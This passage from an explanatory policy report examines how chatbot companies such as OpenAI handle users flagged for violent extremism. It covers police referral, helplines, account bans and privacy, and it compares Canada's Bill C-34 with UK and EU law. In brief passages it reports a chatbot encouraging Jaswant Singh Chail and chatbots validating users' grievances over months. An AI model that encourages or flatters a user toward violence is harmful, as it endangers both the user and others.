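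OpenAI doesn't say how often it refers people to the police over possible violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026 and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation, but it has no figure for these referrals. Without that figure and some record of what the police found, nobody outside the company can estimate the precision of its referrals.

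British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September over the company's failure to warn police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

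### What each response can achieve

Police referral is only one of several things a company can do with a flag, and the evidence for all of them is thin.

| Response | Harm to someone wrongly flagged | Evidence that it works against extremism |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model's reply | Usually slight, such as an overcautious answer | Indirect: safer replies in OpenAI's tests |
| Suggest a helpline or other support | Usually slight, though it may feel like an accusation | No published results |
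| Notify a parent or trusted contact | Loss of privacy, and possibly conflict at home | No published results |
| Close the account | Loss of a tool and of past work | One prominent failure, at Tumbler Ridge |
| Tell the police | Distress, a possible police record and sometimes danger | No published results |

Changing the reply is a sensible first step because it works at a low threshold and nobody has to read the conversation. The test results for OpenAI's safety summaries are encouraging, but they cover only the model's behaviour, and a safe reply may not dissuade a determined user. The method may also be least reliable in long conversations, when a company most needs it. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has acknowledged that its model's safety performance can degrade during long interactions.

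*Signposting* means directing a user to outside help. O'Leary promised to make ChatGPT's suggestions specific to the user's country or region. Ordinary crisis lines exist mainly for people who might harm themselves, so someone who has come to hate his neighbours may not see a reason to call one. A redirection tool from New Zealand is meant to send ChatGPT users who show signs of extremism to more suitable support. No outcome data for it seem to be public. The useful measure would be how many people contact the support service and stay in touch with it, because clicking a link shows only curiosity.

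OpenAI also lets parents link their account to a teenager's. In rare cases, after human review, it notifies them of possible acute distress without showing them the conversation. In April it announced a similar feature for adults, who would choose a trusted contact in advance. The company designed these alerts for distress. Using them for extremism would need care, because a parent may share the teenager's views or be the person the teenager is angry with.

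Closing an account prevents further help through that account, but the user can open another one, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, or move to another company's chatbot. A ban also stops the company from seeing what the user does next. When reviewers think someone may be dangerous, a ban alone is a poor response, because the company loses its best source of information without passing the concern to anyone else.

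Police can visit someone or check whether they own a gun, which a chatbot company can't do. But they can also frighten a harmless teenager or confirm a conspiracy theorist's belief that the state is watching him. When a user clearly states an intent to commit violence, referral to the police is still the only response on the list that can interrupt an attack outside the app. The case for referral is weak when a company has only a rising classifier score or an offensive opinion, since most people with radical ideas never act on them.

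### Privacy and free expression

Critics object that if chatbot conversations can lead to a police visit, the people who most need their beliefs challenged may stop talking. They argue that people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. Someone may use a chatbot to test an idea, express anger or work out why an extremist video appealed to them. This deterrent effect is plausible, but no study reviewed here measures it.

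OpenAI says that only trained staff see flagged conversations, working in secure systems under confidentiality rules, and that users can appeal against a ban. These measures protect against careless reading, but they do less for someone the company reports to the police, because people can't appeal against a referral they don't know about.

Another objection is that referral lets the police avoid the courts. The Epoch Times opinion piece *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that companies will take the Canadian online safety bill's reporting rules as encouragement to disclose sensitive chats. Police might then receive private communications that would otherwise require a judge's authorisation. When someone's life is in urgent danger, waiting for a warrant makes little sense if the police don't yet know that the person posing the threat exists. But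 that doesn't justify handing over months of conversation when one message and a name would be enough.

Companies also have an incentive to report too much, because one that fails to report a killer may face lawsuits and public anger, while few people will hear about a thousand unnecessary reports. Matt Hatfield of OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, told a parliamentary committee in November that companies should have to assess how their safety measures affect privacy and expression. In *OpenMedia to CHPC*, Schuler explains the group's reasoning that the cheapest way to make users "safe" is to restrict their rights.

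Much of the dispute is about whether a company should act on what someone believes or on what they say they will do. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, notes that Canada's protection of expression covers almost any attempt to convey meaning, apart from violence and threats of violence. The label scheme proposed earlier similarly separates endorsement from violent intent. A company could follow it by using signs of hardening only to change the model's replies, and referring users only for violent intent or operational requests. This policy would miss attackers who never mention a plan, but the alternative is to report people for their opinions.

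### The law in Canada

Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is the most direct attempt to regulate these decisions. The government introduced it on 10 June 2026, and it isn't yet law. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the committee studying it had one day of testimony left on 5 December and was due to consider amendments in the new year.

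The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would cover large chatbot services, and the government could add smaller ones that pose a significant risk. This matters for purpose-built extremist chatbots, which may have few users. The main provisions for chatbots are:

- Operators must reduce the risk that their chatbot communicates harmful content, including content meant to recruit people to commit or facilitate violent extremism.
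- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff.
- A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, must publish guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP.
- Operators must report their criteria for notifying the police, if they have any, and how many notifications they made.

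The guidelines would apply where there are "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious injury. Suspicion of a risk is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's, which requires the risk to be imminent and credible. But under the bill, companies "should" notify the police in the circumstances the guidelines describe, and they have no express duty to do so. The bill's clearest effect would be to reveal the number of referrals, which OpenAI doesn't currently publish.

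Interrupting a conversation can stop helpful replies as well as harmful ones. In Jaswant Singh Chail's case, it would have prevented the chatbot's encouragement, but it might also have prevented the words that led him to give himself up. Interrupting might still be the safer rule for chatbots as unreliable as the one he used.

Under the bill, operators don't have to search proactively for harmful content. But to interrupt a conversation in which a user announces an attack, they would need some way to notice the announcement. The chatbot could do this as it processes each message, without sending anything to a reviewer. The bill also does little about the hardening of users' views, because a chatbot can validate a grievance for months without recruiting anyone, inciting violence or fomenting hatred.

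Chatbot users would have weaker protection than social-media users in two respects. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says the law would not require services to limit expression unreasonably, but in the bill's June text that safeguard accompanies the rules on age checks and on harmful content on social media, and the chatbot rules have no equivalent. The exclusion for private messages also covers social media and other online services but not chatbots. The regulator would still have to consider expression, equality and privacy when writing its guidelines.

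Critics disagree about whether the bill goes too far or not far enough. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that the bill fell short of what the province wanted. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations. For police referral, the contents of the guidelines will matter more than the clause requiring them.

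### The law in the UK and the EU

Section 38B of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 could apply to a reviewer who reads about a plot. A person who has information that they know or believe might help prevent an act of terrorism commits an offence if they don't disclose it and have no reasonable excuse. The section doesn't require anyone to look for such information, and it wouldn't cover a planned shooting with no terrorist motive.

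The Online Safety Act 2023 requires search engines and services where users encounter each other's content to deal with illegal material, including terrorist content. Parliament did not design it around private conversations with a chatbot. The Act applies more clearly to a recruiter persona that one user creates for others to chat with than to a general chatbot that gradually comes to agree with a single user.

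The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a general duty to report. Under Article 18, a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a likely crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. Unlike the British offence, this duty isn't limited to terrorism. Under Article 8, services have no general obligation to monitor what they store. The Act defines hosting as storing information that users provide, at their request, and how far this covers a private chatbot conversation is debatable. OpenAI does publish transparency reports under the Act.

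Under both the British offence and Article 18, the duty to report begins once somebody knows something, which gives companies an awkward incentive to review fewer flags. The more flags a company sends to human reviewers, the more it knows and must report, and a company that reviews none may have no duty to report at all.
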